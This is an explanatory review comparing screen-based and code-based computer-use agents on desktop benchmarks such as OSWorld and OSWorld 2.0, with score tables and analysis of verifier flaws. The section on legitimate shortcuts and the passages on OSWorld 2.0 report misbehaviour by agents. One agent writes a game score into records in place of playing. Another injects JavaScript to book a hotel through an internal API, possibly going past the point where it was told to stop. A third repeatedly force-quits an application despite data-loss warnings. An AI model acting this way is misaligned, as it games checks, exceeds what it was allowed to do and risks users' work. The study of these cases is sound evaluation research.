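The rise is far too large to come from the repairs, but small differences between the top scores mean little. Qwen-CUA's lead over Opus 4.8 is about ten tasks out of 360. XLANG Lab, which maintains the test, helped build Qwen-CUA, and Opus did better on most of the other tests in the same paper. Aggarwal and colleagues' 91.6% comes from 50 tasks chosen to give nearly the same ranking as a larger set, not from the full test. The harness also affects scores. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 61.8% through a direct connection and 75.6% through Codex. OSWorld's desktop also includes a terminal, so an agent with a high score may not have done everything by clicking.

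Developers usually compare these scores with a human baseline of 72.4%. Xie and colleagues measured this by giving the original tasks to computer science students who had basic computer skills but had not used the programs before. XLANG Lab kept the figure for OSWorld-Verified without announcing a new human test, so some of the students' failures may reflect faults in the tasks that the lab later fixed. The best agents now clearly outperform these students on short tasks, but the comparison does not show that agents outperform people who use the software every day.

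### The case for the screen

The main argument for GUI agents is that they can operate almost any program a person can, without help from its maker. Using an API requires that one exists and that the user has access to it, but an old accounting program or a closed design tool may have only a graphical interface. Xie and colleagues therefore considered screenshots alone the best long-term approach, even though they gave some of the worst results in 2024. Accessibility trees are often incomplete and can run to tens of thousands of tokens. An agent may also have only an image of the screen to work from if it cannot install software on the machine.

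An agent that acts through screenshots and clicks can't use every program, because a program's maker can block it. Some websites showed XLANG Lab's agents CAPTCHAs or blocked their IP addresses, so the lab had to route some tasks through other addresses and move others to different sites.

An agent that can reach a program may still use it poorly. Qwen-CUA scored 46.3% on a test that covers more than 200 applications. It fully completed only 18.5% of OSWorld 2.0, a separate test whose tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. Newer models probably do much better on the first test. Aggarwal and colleagues report more than 90% for GPT-6 Astra on a selection from it, although they ran the model through Codex and the scoring may differ. *Qwen-CUA* recommends using the screen as a fallback when code and structured tools cannot do the job.

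Another argument for using the graphical interface is that designers build information and safeguards into it. A booking form may offer only the dates on which rooms are free, fill in the usual currency and keep the Submit button grey until the user enters a phone number. An agent that works through the form encounters each of these limits when it becomes relevant. The spreadsheet script from the earlier example would overwrite an existing file called north_large.xlsx without warning, whereas LibreOffice would ask whether to replace it.

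This protection has limits too. A well-designed API can enforce the same rules, often more reliably, because it can reject a bad request whatever the agent does. A confirmation dialog helps only if the agent considers the question before clicking. An agent trained on final-state rewards might learn to click through "Replace existing file?" to finish the task, unless its training also penalised losing the old file.

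## Which interface does better on the same desktop tasks?

Published scores for GUI agents and code agents mostly come from different tests, so they can't be used to tell which interface works better. *MacAgentBench* (2026) compares several of these tests. SWE-bench has 2,294 software problems and Terminal-Bench has 89 command-line tasks, and both allow only the command line. OSWorld also allows the screen. If a code agent scored 80% on Terminal-Bench and a GUI agent scored 60% on OSWorld, the gap could come from differences in the tasks, the starting files, the scoring or the permitted actions.

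The choice of tasks alone can determine which interface does better. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, every command-line agent beat every GUI agent on phone tasks designed to favour the command line.

A matched comparison gives both kinds of agent the same tasks, starting states and verifiers, and changes only the actions they may take. Let s(m, i, t) be 1 if model m solves task t through interface i, and 0 if it fails. Over N tasks, the screen's advantage for that model is:

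Δ(m) = (1/N) Σₜ [s(m, GUI, t) − s(m, CLI, t)]

Tasks that the model solves through both interfaces, or through neither, add nothing to Δ. The comparison must use the same model for both interfaces, because otherwise Δ also measures which model is better. Two papers from 2026 report same-model comparisons on desktop tasks.

### How the tasks were matched

Zhou and colleagues built their 440 tasks mainly from those in *OpenComputer*. They chose 18 applications that already had a skill layer and sorted the tasks into 12 kinds of work, such as audio editing and spreadsheets.

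Many of the original instructions told the agent which menus to open, which would have favoured the graphical interface. The new instructions describe only the result. For example, one task for the audio editor Audacity asks for three new mono tracks called Drums, Bass and Synth, in that order. The team also removed tasks that made sense through only one interface, added others to restore the balance, and inspected the final set by hand. An agent passes a task only if the final state satisfies every check.

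The GUI agents could click, drag, scroll and type, but could not open a terminal or a scripting console, even through the screen. The CLI agents ran in Codex or Claude Code and had a shell for finding and running skills and inspecting files. Their prompt banned them from changing the target files with Python, text-editing commands or any other direct method. If the skills offered no way to do a task, the agent had to declare it infeasible.

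### CLI-Anything, the skill layer

The skills came from a project that *CLI-Anything* (Yang, Fan and Huang, 2026) describes as a way to turn desktop applications into sets of commands for agents. To add an application, a builder finds the part of the program that carries out its operations, matches menu actions to internal functions, and groups them into commands. The commands return structured text and come with a file of instructions for the agent.

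The version for Blender, the 3D modelling program, has 53 public commands, such as `object add cube` and `material create`. These commands edit a scene description in JSON, which an agent can read easily. To produce a picture, the software translates the description into a Python script, runs the script in Blender itself, and then checks that an output file exists.

Yang and colleagues support their approach with demonstrations, usage figures and a catalogue of 65 such command sets, but they do not report how often agents complete tasks with them. The comparison by Zhou and colleagues is therefore a useful test of the skill layer itself.

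The CLI agents could not write their own commands when one was missing, so the study compares the graphical interface with one prepared set of commands per application, not with code in general.

### Scores and times

The best CLI agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, completed 48.2% of the tasks, against 59.1% for GPT-5.4 on the screen. Since these are different models, the fairer comparison is between the three models that Zhou and colleagues tested through both interfaces:

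| Model | Score by screen | Score by skills | Time by screen | Time by skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 456 s | 254 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | 346 s | 249 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | 245 s | 209 s |

The graphical interface's advantage ranges from 24 to 35 points, far more than chance would produce over 440 tasks. But each model used a different harness for each interface, so some of the gap may come from the harness.

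GPT-5.5 scored twice as high as GPT-5.4 with the same skills and harness. The score rose from 0% to 47.2% on spreadsheets and from 5.1% to 64.1% on documents, so the older models had failed many tasks that the skills made possible. Zhou and colleagues emphasise that GPT-5.4 using the screen still beat the stronger GPT-5.5 using skills, which suggests that a good interface can make up for a weaker model. But they did not test GPT-5.5 on the screen, so the gap between the two interfaces is unknown for their strongest model.

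The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. The next table compares the best agent for each interface and shows how GPT-5.5 did after the researchers repaired the skills. The number of tasks in each row can be inferred from the percentages.

| Kind of work | Tasks | GPT-5.4, screen | GPT-5.5, original skills | GPT-5.5, repaired skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web (Chrome) | 17 | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
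| Graphics debugging | 41 | 51.2% | 9.8% | 48.8% |
| Presentations | 32 | 78.1% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| Audio | 49 | 73.5% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
| Notes and references | 49 | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| Communication (Zoom) | 20 | 70.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| Spreadsheets | 36 | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Video and streaming | 38 | 60.5% | 60.5% | 86.8% |
| Visual design | 51 | 47.1% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| Documents | 39 | 51.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
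| Game development | 19 | 84.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| CAD and 3D | 49 | 46.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| All tasks | 440 | 59.1% | 48.2% | 69.3% |

Zhou and colleagues argue that graphical interfaces work best when the screen lays out the steps of a job, as the slides and menus of a presentation program do, and that commands work best when the result has a clear structure. In one task, agents had to create a four-page diagram of a software system in the drawing program draw.io. The result is mostly a list of named pages and labelled shapes, plus a few connections, though the task looks visual. All the CLI agents completed it, and all the GUI agents failed. In the runs the researchers inspected, the GUI agents ran out of steps with only part of the diagram drawn.

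Spreadsheets don't fit this explanation well. A workbook is highly structured, yet agents using the screen scored 14 points higher. The most likely reason is that the spreadsheet skills were poor or hard to use, since an agent that could program would have had good spreadsheet libraries. The table therefore partly measures the quality of the commands prepared for each application.

### How each kind of agent failed

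Zhou and colleagues sampled 80 failed runs each from the best CLI agent and the best GUI agent, and assigned each failure one main cause. They attributed 75 of the 80 CLI failures to skills that lacked an operation or did not work as documented.

In one of these failures, the agent had to change the labels of four objects in an existing FreeCAD file. The FreeCAD skill tried to read the file as if it were in the skill's own JSON format, and crashed. The agent found no other permitted command and declared the task infeasible. An agent allowed to write code could probably have changed the labels through FreeCAD's Python interface. The crash may also reflect a weakness in CLI-Anything's design. Its private JSON format is convenient for building something new, but users often want to change files they already have.

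CLI agents also had to supply details that a graphical program fills in automatically. Another task asked for a sphere with a radius of 15 mm and the label "Planet". FreeCAD gives each object an internal name as well as a visible label, and a sphere created through the menus gets the internal name "Sphere". The CLI agent used "Planet" for both. All the checks on the sphere failed because the verifier searched for the internal name "Sphere", which the instruction didn't mention.

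Identical scoring can therefore still favour one interface. In the sphere task, it favoured the GUI. One Zoom task may have favoured code, because it named the settings by their keys in a configuration file that the GUI agent was not allowed to edit. The researchers do not estimate how many tasks have such a bias.

Of the 80 failures with the GUI, 49 were errors in carrying out a sequence of steps, such as doing them in the wrong order or skipping a confirmation. In the other 31, the agent could not find the right control. These causes overlap, since an agent may miss a menu because it does not know the procedure.

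Zhou and colleagues rewrote 176 tasks to include menu paths and step-by-step directions, to test whether knowing the procedure would help. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, a gain of one task, and its average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds. The directions saved the agent some searching, but it still made mistakes following them. Better instructions alone would probably not fix most of these failures.

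### Why 69.3% is an upper bound

The researchers then tested how much the CLI agent would gain from more complete skills. They measured coverage as:

coverage = checks that the skills can reliably satisfy / all checks in the verifiers

Coverage was 37.6% at first. Codex with GPT-5.5 compared the verifiers' code with the skills' code and added or repaired commands where needed. It tested the new commands against the same verifiers until coverage reached 100%. GPT-5.5's score then rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, and its average time fell from 188 to 163 seconds.

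The builder of the new skills in effect knew how the tasks would be graded. The repaired commands produce exactly what these verifiers check for, and nobody has shown that they would help as much with other requests. The GUI agents received no comparable help. Zhou and colleagues therefore call the result an upper bound rather than a fair score for the command line. The bound covers only what this agent could gain from better skills on these tasks, so a stronger model, or one allowed to write its own programs, might do better.

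Of the agent's net gain of 93 tasks, 64 were in notes and references, audio, and graphics debugging. It solved five fewer tasks in total on documents and spreadsheets, which could easily be chance.

The repair also suggests that missing or faulty commands explain fewer failures than the error analysis implies. GPT-5.5 had failed 228 tasks with the original skills. If such commands were the only obstacle in 94% of them, complete skills should have fixed about 214, but the net gain was less than half of that. Many tasks probably had a second obstacle, since an agent with every necessary command still has to choose the right ones and combine them correctly.

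### When the agent can write scripts

*OpenComputer* reports a smaller comparison in which the CLI agent could write code. The comparison excludes applications unsuitable for a terminal, leaving 343 of the benchmark's 1,000 tasks and 14 of its 33 applications. The CLI agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6 running in Claude Code, with access to CLI-Anything.

| Agent | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
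| GPT-5.4, screen | 75.2% | 288 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, screen | 73.0% | 622 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, command line | 67.2% | 141 s |

With the same model, the command line was more than four times as fast as the graphical interface but scored 5.8 points lower on success, a difference of about 20 tasks. The graphical interface's lead could be chance, since the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 7 points if the two scores are treated as independent samples. But the tasks had been selected to suit the command line, and the graphical interface still did at least about as well. Its lead would probably be larger across all 33 applications.

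Sonnet 4.6 scored 24 points higher on the screen in *OpenComputer* than in the study by Zhou and colleagues, and 42 points higher through the command line. Easier tasks or clearer instructions could explain why both scores were higher. The larger difference for the command line fits the idea that the ban on scripting had held the agent back, although task selection may also have contributed.

The studies are not independent, because they share their tasks, CLI-Anything and several authors. A fault in one of the original verifiers could therefore affect both results.

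Those verifiers are Python programs that read an application's state directly, for example from its database or through LibreOffice's programming interface. On 120 completed runs, they agreed with human judges on 113, while a language model working from screenshots agreed on 95. An early verifier for the photo program darktable looked for tags in the wrong database and marked four of ten checks as failed, although the agent had done everything correctly. The developers had the verifier corrected. The remaining disagreement, 7 runs in 120, is about as large as the gap between Sonnet's two scores, but it would distort the comparison only if errors affected one interface more than the other.

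Automatic scoring may also favour code by excluding tasks that a program can't check. Yang and colleagues argue that if a program can check a piece of work, a program can often produce it too. The repaired skills support this, since commands could eventually satisfy every check. If the argument is right, benchmarks that rely only on automatic checks contain mostly work that code can do in principle. *OpenComputer* excluded 17 tasks because at least one requirement needed visual judgment, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connected the right boxes. A benchmark of such tasks would probably favour the graphical interface.

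### Faster attempts and faster results

The command line was faster in every same-model pair, but an agent that fails quickly also has a low average time. A more useful measure is average time divided by success rate, which gives the total running time per task solved.

| Model and study | Screen | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, *OpenComputer* | 852 s | 210 s |
| Sonnet 4.6, Zhou and colleagues | 500 s | 828 s |
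| Opus 4.7, Zhou and colleagues | 620 s | 1,024 s |
| GPT-5.4, Zhou and colleagues | 771 s | 1,047 s |

With only the original skills, the command line took less time per attempt than the graphical interface but more time per success. With free scripting, it was about four times as fast by both measures. A user who can easily check the results and retry failed tasks may prefer the scripting agent even if it succeeds slightly less often. If a mistake would be serious or hard to notice, a success rate a few points higher may matter more than saving several minutes of running time.

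Times varied much more between the two studies than success rates did. Sonnet 4.6 took 622 seconds per task through the graphical interface in one study and 245 in the other, while GPT-5.4 took 288 and 456. Differences between the tasks must explain some of this, but the two models' times changed in opposite directions, which suggests that the harness, the step limits or the speed of the companies' servers also affected them. Both studies also predate the much faster GUI agents of September 2026. The fourfold difference is therefore a poor guide to how current models would compare.

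### Evidence from newer tests

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of either study with newer models. Two later tests are similar, but neither includes an agent that works only through code.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Universe*, ran agents on 244 OSWorld tasks, first with the screen alone and then with the screen and a command line. Both versions used the same instructions, starting states and verifiers, except that the second also told the agent where to find the input file. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% with the screen and 68.0% with both, a difference of three tasks. With the command line added, it completed four more of the 47 spreadsheet tasks and three more of the 46 Chrome tasks, but three fewer of the 26 tasks in the image editor GIMP. The spreadsheet gain is small, but it supports the suspicion that the poor spreadsheet results of Zhou and colleagues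 came from the skill layer and not from a general weakness of commands.

The results on these 244 tasks probably understate the value of the command line, because Shi and colleagues left out OSWorld's operating-system tasks and those that involve several applications. The agent in *HybridCUA* (2026) was trained to use both interfaces. It took 84% of its steps on operating-system tasks through the command line, which gives direct access to files and settings, but 74% of its steps on Chrome tasks through the screen. Zhou and colleagues' results also favor the screen for web tasks, with the best GUI agent scoring 88.2% and the best CLI agent 35.3% even after the repairs.

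In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 in Codex on OSWorld tasks with and without screenshots and mouse control. The agent could write code throughout. It scored 65.6% with everything available and 66.1% without screenshots and mouse control, a difference within the normal variation between runs, although it needed about 12% more steps without them. It could still read the accessibility tree and operate buttons and menus by name. When the researchers removed that ability instead and restored the screenshots and mouse, the score fell to 62.8%.

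GPT-5.4 could evidently do most of these tasks without seeing the screen when it had code and a text description of the controls, but this does not show that code alone would have been enough. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but always with code, the accessibility tree and the screen together.

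## Do agents that are given a screen use code anyway?

In the matched comparisons, researchers chose which interface each agent could use. On an ordinary desktop, the agent can often choose for itself, because even with only a mouse and keyboard it can open a terminal and type commands.

### OSWorld 2.0 and its two scores

The most detailed evidence on what agents choose comes from *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which XLANG Lab and its collaborators released in June as a harder successor to OSWorld. It has 108 workflows, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes for the original tasks. In one, the agent has to submit an expenses claim. It reads the guidelines, finds receipts in an email account, matches them to bank charges and copies the employee's details from an old report. A new email that changes the claim can arrive while it works,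 and if the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user before submitting.

Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, which the verifiers check at the end. The partial score is the average share of checkpoint credit per task. Full completion is the share of tasks in which the agent satisfied every checkpoint:

partial = (1/N) Σₜ Σₖ wₜₖcₜₖ  full = (1/N) Σₜ Πₖ cₜₖ

Here cₜₖ is 1 if the agent satisfied checkpoint k of task t and 0 if not, and the weights wₜₖ add up to 1 within each task. The two scores can be far apart. If an agent had an independent 97% chance of satisfying each of a task's 27 checkpoints, it would fully complete only 44% of the tasks.

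The best agent in the June paper, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. Newer models do much better, but their developers have used different versions of the test. Anthropic fixed some task files and grading scripts before it ran Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives only a partial score, for the tasks that work without internet access. Snorkel AI, a research partner on the benchmark, publishes a leaderboard with both full and partial scores, and Steel.dev collects results from other sources, including Google's for Gemini 4 Argon. The table shows results available by late November 2026.

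| Model | Reported by | Version of the test | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Yuan and colleagues | June release | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yuan and colleagues | June release | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | Not stated | 62.7% | 27.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, two entries | Snorkel AI | Not stated | 68.3% and 77.7% | 31.4% and 44.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | August release with fixes | 75.4% | 39.6% |
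| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | August release with fixes | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google, listed by Steel.dev | August release, offline tasks | 69.2% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | August release, offline tasks | 72.6% | Not given |

Full completion has roughly doubled since June. The ranking at the top is much less certain, because Opus 5 at its maximum effort has scored from 31% to 44%, depending on the run. OpenAI's 72.6% for Astra is not the share of workflows the model finishes, and it comes without a full-completion score. Trackers also rank models differently, since Epoch AI charts full completion and Steel.dev sorts by partial credit.

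### How much of the work went through code

Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, API calls or file operations. Claude Opus 4.7 devoted about 37% to these and about 37% to the graphical interface. Across all the models analyzed, clicks made up 27.4% of actions, terminal commands 24.7%, and keyboard shortcuts and waiting 14% each.

So agents that received screenshots still used code a lot. The action counts probably understate its role, since one command can replace dozens of clicks. The paper's text describes the 78% figure as a share of the model's budget, but the accompanying chart presents it as a share of strategies across the 108 tasks. The figure may therefore reflect how the researchers classified stretches of work or whole runs, rather than a simple count of actions.

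The researchers caution that the profiles come from one run per model and don't separate a model's strategy from its general ability. They treat the profiles as descriptive and draw no causal conclusions from them.

The harness may also explain part of the difference. The Claude models acted through Anthropic's computer-use tool, while GPT-5.5 wrote its mouse and keyboard actions as Python commands. Because GPT-5.5 was already writing Python, it may have been more inclined to solve the whole task that way. If the harness ran any Python it received, GPT-5.5 could also have opened files directly, while the Claude models had to type commands into a terminal window.

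Using more code did not clearly lead to better results. With several actions allowed per turn, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score (49.5% and 48.9%), and GPT-5.5 generated a quarter as much text. Opus 4.7 fully completed more of the tasks (18.2%, compared with 13.0% for GPT-5.5), but the difference is about six tasks in a single run and could be due to chance.

The two models failed in different ways. One task involved recording approved purchases in a workbook while new messages changed the rules. GPT-5.5 edited the XML inside the workbook file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new rows. Opus 4.7 worked more through the program's interface and kept the workbook intact, but missed an approval recorded in Salesforce. In another task, the agent had to create a "Morph" transition in a presentation. GPT-5.5 rendered the animation as a series of frames, which may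 look similar but isn't an editable transition. Opus 4.7 searched through the program's interface and produced an approximation made of pictures.

Switching between code and the screen may work worse than sticking to either. MiniMax M3 switched the most, and 45% of its runs earned no credit, compared with 31% for Opus 4.7 and 19% for GPT-5.5. However, MiniMax M3 is also a weaker model, and failing may itself lead a model to keep changing its approach.

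### Coding agents on a test of screen use

The reverse experiment is to give a coding agent tasks meant for the screen. Bowen Wang's *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) describes runs of Codex and Claude Code on OSWorld-Verified, the corrected version of OSWorld. Each agent ran inside the task's desktop and received the ordinary instruction, with no added component for operating the graphical interface.

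| Model | Coding agent, original scoring | Coding agent, after an audit | Same model as a GUI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (Codex) | 54.0% | 71.8% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Claude Code) | 49.9% | 68.5% | 78.0% |

Even the original scores are striking for a test of screen use, and they are higher than an earlier estimate would suggest. In Epoch AI's 2025 review of OSWorld, one researcher classified every task and another checked a sample. They concluded that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, such as force-quitting a frozen program from the command line. In another 30%, scripts can replace much of the intended graphical work. In one of these tasks, the agent must fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it. The agent may have to look at the screen to find out which spreadsheet the user means, but a few lines of Python can do the rest.

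Codex passed more tasks than these two groups contain. The reviewers may have been cautious, the 2026 models may have found methods the reviewers hadn't thought of, or the coding agents may sometimes have used the screen. An agent with a shell can usually take a screenshot or run a program that moves the mouse, and the description of the experiment doesn't mention a ban on this.

The audit reduces the gap between the interfaces from 25 points to 7 for GPT-5.5, and from 28 to about 10 for Opus 4.7. The main text of the post doesn't list the verdicts that the audit changed, but OSWorld's design suggests some likely ones. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, usually because the application lacks the feature that the user wants. A coding agent might produce the result without the application and fail for not declaring the task impossible. A verifier may also inspect an open window that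 doesn't show the agent's changes to the underlying file. If it saves that window first, it could overwrite those changes with the old version.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models served as judges, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of the runs. In 8 of the 57 runs from OSWorld (14%), the agent had done the task, often with a valid solution that the verifier didn't recognise. Another two runs involved a broken task, such as reporting the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery.

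Bowen Wang's audit raised the coding agents' scores by the equivalent of 39% of Codex's failures and 37% of Claude Code's, well over twice the rate that Dong and colleagues found. OSWorld's verifiers may be especially prone to rejecting work done in code, or the audit may have been more lenient. The audit also didn't cover the GUI agents. If 14% of their failures were wrongly marked too, their scores would rise by about three points, and they would lead the coding agents by 10 points with GPT-5.5 and 13 with Opus 4.7. The audited scores show that coding agents can do most of these tasks, but they are weak evidence that code works nearly as well as the screen.

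### Why the agents use code

The simplest explanation is that code is the better tool for much of this work. GPT-5.5's low token use on OSWorld 2.0 and the coding agent's speed in *OpenComputer* both fit this explanation.

Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues that agents work around the interface because they are bad at using it. Steelman Labs develops GUI models, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but its examples from OSWorld 2.0 are worth taking seriously. To book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 injected JavaScript into the page, read the site's source code, found an internal API and sent the reservation there. Both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus bought a train ticket by sending a request to the site's API. Working out how a website communicates with its server is harder than clicking its buttons, as a person would. Steelman Labs concludes that the agents resort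 to it because they can't complete the task by clicking.

The hotel task is better evidence than most that agents use code to get around things they can't do on screen. A promotional pop-up moves across the page, and by the time an agent has looked at a screenshot and chosen where to click, the close button has moved. Yuan and colleagues observed agents clicking where it had been. Calling the API is a sensible workaround for an agent this slow. Overall, only 11% of the tasks that people could do in under half an hour were also easy for the agents, and the researchers attribute much of this gap to tasks that need quick reactions or a careful look at the result.

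Other parts of Steelman Labs' argument are weaker. It states that agents bypassed most tasks instead of solving them as intended, but Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden information from an application in about 14%. Steelman Labs also cites WebGames, the set of small browser challenges, as evidence that more computing power does not close the gap between people and models. But the best reported score on that test roughly doubled during 2025, partly with the help of extra browser tools.

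The comparison between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 is also evidence against the simple argument that agents use code mainly because they are bad at using a screen. The two models have almost identical scores as GUI agents on the original OSWorld, yet GPT-5.5 relied on code about twice as much. If poor screen skills were the main cause, the two should avoid the screen about equally. Training is another plausible explanation, since a model that has practised programming far more than clicking may default to code even when it could use the screen and code is not the better tool.

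A direct test would have an agent repeat the tasks in which it chose code, this time without a terminal, scripts or the browser's developer tools. If it succeeded but took much longer, code was probably just the more efficient choice. If it failed at steps that ordinary users find easy, such as closing a pop-up, the avoidance explanation would look much stronger. The comparison by Shi and colleagues comes close to this test for short tasks. GPT-5.5 did almost as well with the screen alone as with a command line added, so it rarely needed code for those tasks. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison on the long workflows of OSWorld 2.0.

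Researchers could also change the interface but keep the task the same. If GPT-5.5 still called the hotel site's API when the pop-up stayed still, the pop-up's movement could not be the reason.

Comparing newer models could also test whether agents use code because they can't click accurately. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which measures how accurately a model finds controls in dense professional software, OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If inaccurate clicking is the reason agents use code, Astra should use less of it than Sol on the same workflows. The result would not be conclusive, because Astra is also a better programmer, but if it used much less code, that would be hard to explain another way.

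On current evidence, agents probably use code for some moving or highly visual interfaces because they can't work through the screen. This is a poor explanation for spreadsheets and files, where they usually can and code is often quicker.

### When is a shortcut legitimate?

A shortcut is legitimate if it produces what the user asked for, without damage the user would object to, and by a route the agent is allowed to take. Some shortcuts instead produce only what the verifier checks. The difference doesn't depend on whether the agent used code, as these cases show:

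| Request | Shortcut | Does the user get what they asked for? |
|---|---|---|
| Fill blank cells with the value above | Edit the workbook with a script | Yes, if the rest of the workbook survives |
| Buy a train ticket | Send the order to the website's API | Probably, but without any checks built into the form |
| Add approved purchases to a workbook | Edit the file's XML and overwrite a protected row | No, and the workbook is now wrong |
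| Find the shortest walking route | Give a driving route with the same waypoints | No, but a weak verifier would accept it |
| Play a game | Write a score of 150 into the game's records | No, although the records suggest otherwise |

In the purchase-order case, the agent tried a shortcut that failed, and it wasn't trying to fool anyone. Yuan and colleagues give the walking route as an example of the loopholes they looked for when they audited their tasks. In the game, which Steelman Labs describes, Opus 4.7 decided after nearly 200 steps to set the score through an API "to be safe". Setting the score cannot replace playing, because a score is supposed to record how somebody played.

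The hotel booking is less clear. According to Steel.dev, the agent was told to go to the booking page, select the Deluxe Suite and stop before the user enters personal information. If GPT-5.5's request only recorded the choice of suite, the user may have got what they wanted. If it made a reservation, as Steelman Labs describes, the agent went past the point where it was told to stop, which the form would have shown.

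An agent can get the right result using a method it didn't have permission to use. A website's owner may intend an internal API only for the site's own pages. Yuan and colleagues consider bypassing the interface a safety concern because the agents tended to do it after meeting an obstacle, when a careful assistant might have stopped to ask. In one run, an agent responded to an unexpected prompt by repeatedly force-quitting LibreOffice, and it ignored the program's warnings about recovering documents. The user could have lost unsaved work even if the final file had passed every check.

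### What a GUI score measures

Final-state verifiers ignore the route an agent takes, so a benchmark score can combine very different successes. Suppose that out of N tasks, an agent does G through the interface and B through a legitimate bypass. It passes another F without doing what the user asked, and the verifier wrongly rejects M tasks that it did correctly. Then:

reported score = (G + B + F) / N
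tasks really done = (G + B + M) / N
tasks done through the interface = at least G / N

The last line includes "at least" because the agent may also have used the interface for some of the rejected tasks. Benchmarks normally publish only the figure in the first line, which measures neither how much work the agent can do nor how well it uses a screen.

Dong and colleagues estimate M for OSWorld but not F, because they examined only failed runs. Epoch AI did find verifiers that were too easy to satisfy. In one task, the user complains that the spreadsheet cells are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The verifier checks only that the zoom level is below the original 260%, so it would accept 10%, an unreadable size. It is unclear how often agents benefit from such gaps. Epoch AI also noted that an agent could, in principle, find OSWorld's published answer files online and copy them,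 but knew of no case of this happening.

The size of B matters more for claims about screen use, and the experiments with coding agents give a rough idea of how large it could be. GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% as a GUI agent, and Codex with the same model passed 71.8% after the audit. At most, the GUI agent could have used code for every task that Codex passed. Only 6.9 points of its score would then depend on the screen, which is about a quarter of the tasks that Codex failed. The part that depends on the screen must be much larger, given how well GPT-5.5 did with the screen alone in the tests by Shi and colleagues, but the 78.7% score doesn't show this by itself.

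The official OSWorld-Verified results partly address this by listing GUI models separately from agents with extra tools. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in the GUI category, from a single run. But the category describes only the tools the harness provides. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for editing spreadsheets in a run where the harness gave it no tool for running code.

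Scoring the steps as well as the result would reveal more. Yi Dong's *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses language models to judge whether the agent met each one. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% on this measure and 83.4% on OSWorld's final-state scoring. The two scores measure different things, so the difference of about eight points isn't an estimate of cheating. If the subgoals describe the route a person would take through the menus, a legitimate script may also lose points.

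For ten kinds of difficulty, such as a moving interface or information that changes partway through a task, OSWorld 2.0 labels whether an agent handled the difficulty, failed because of it, or never really faced it. An agent that uses a shortcut to avoid a difficulty can fall into the last group, even if it passes the task. Its success then shows that it can complete the task, but not that it could have handled the difficulty.

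## What happens when one agent has both code and a screen?

Some of the agents tested on OSWorld 2.0 had to open a terminal window on the screen before they could type a command. A hybrid agent has a shell or a code interpreter among its own actions, so its action space is the union of two sets:

A = A_GUI ∪ A_code

In principle the larger set can't hurt. If V(A) is the success rate of the best possible policy with the actions A, then

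V(A_GUI ∪ A_code) ≥ max(V(A_GUI), V(A_code))

because the best policy can ignore any actions it doesn't need. A real agent only has the policy it learned, which now has to choose between code and the screen at every step. If it chooses badly, it can do worse than an agent with the screen alone.

The right choice often depends on facts that the agent hasn't checked. In the orders.xlsx example, a script can filter the rows in one action. But if the user has the workbook open with unsaved changes, the script will read the last saved version.

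### CoAct-1 gives the choice to a planner

Hybrid agents appeared early on the web. *Beyond Browsing* (2024), by Yueqi Song, Frank Xu and colleagues, let agents call websites' APIs as well as browse. CoAct-1 brought free-form code to the desktop in 2025. Its Orchestrator, which ran on OpenAI's o3, split the user's request into subtasks and gave each to a Programmer or a GUI Operator. The Programmer wrote Python or Bash for up to 20 rounds, and the GUI Operator could take up to 25 mouse and keyboard actions.

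The Orchestrator never operates the computer itself. When a worker finishes, another model summarizes the worker's history for the Orchestrator, which also receives a screenshot. The system then clears the worker's memory. This keeps old details out of the next subtask, but the GUI Operator can get information about the Programmer's changes only from the Orchestrator or the screen.

Song and colleagues reported that CoAct-1 scored 60.8% on OSWorld, compared with 56.0% for Agent S2.5, the best screen-based system in their comparison. However, CoAct-1 had a limit of 150 steps, while Agent S2.5 had 100. With a limit of 100 steps, CoAct-1 scored 59.9%, a lead of about 14 tasks over Agent S2.5. With only 15 steps, it scored 39.8%, below the 42.4% of another screen-based system.

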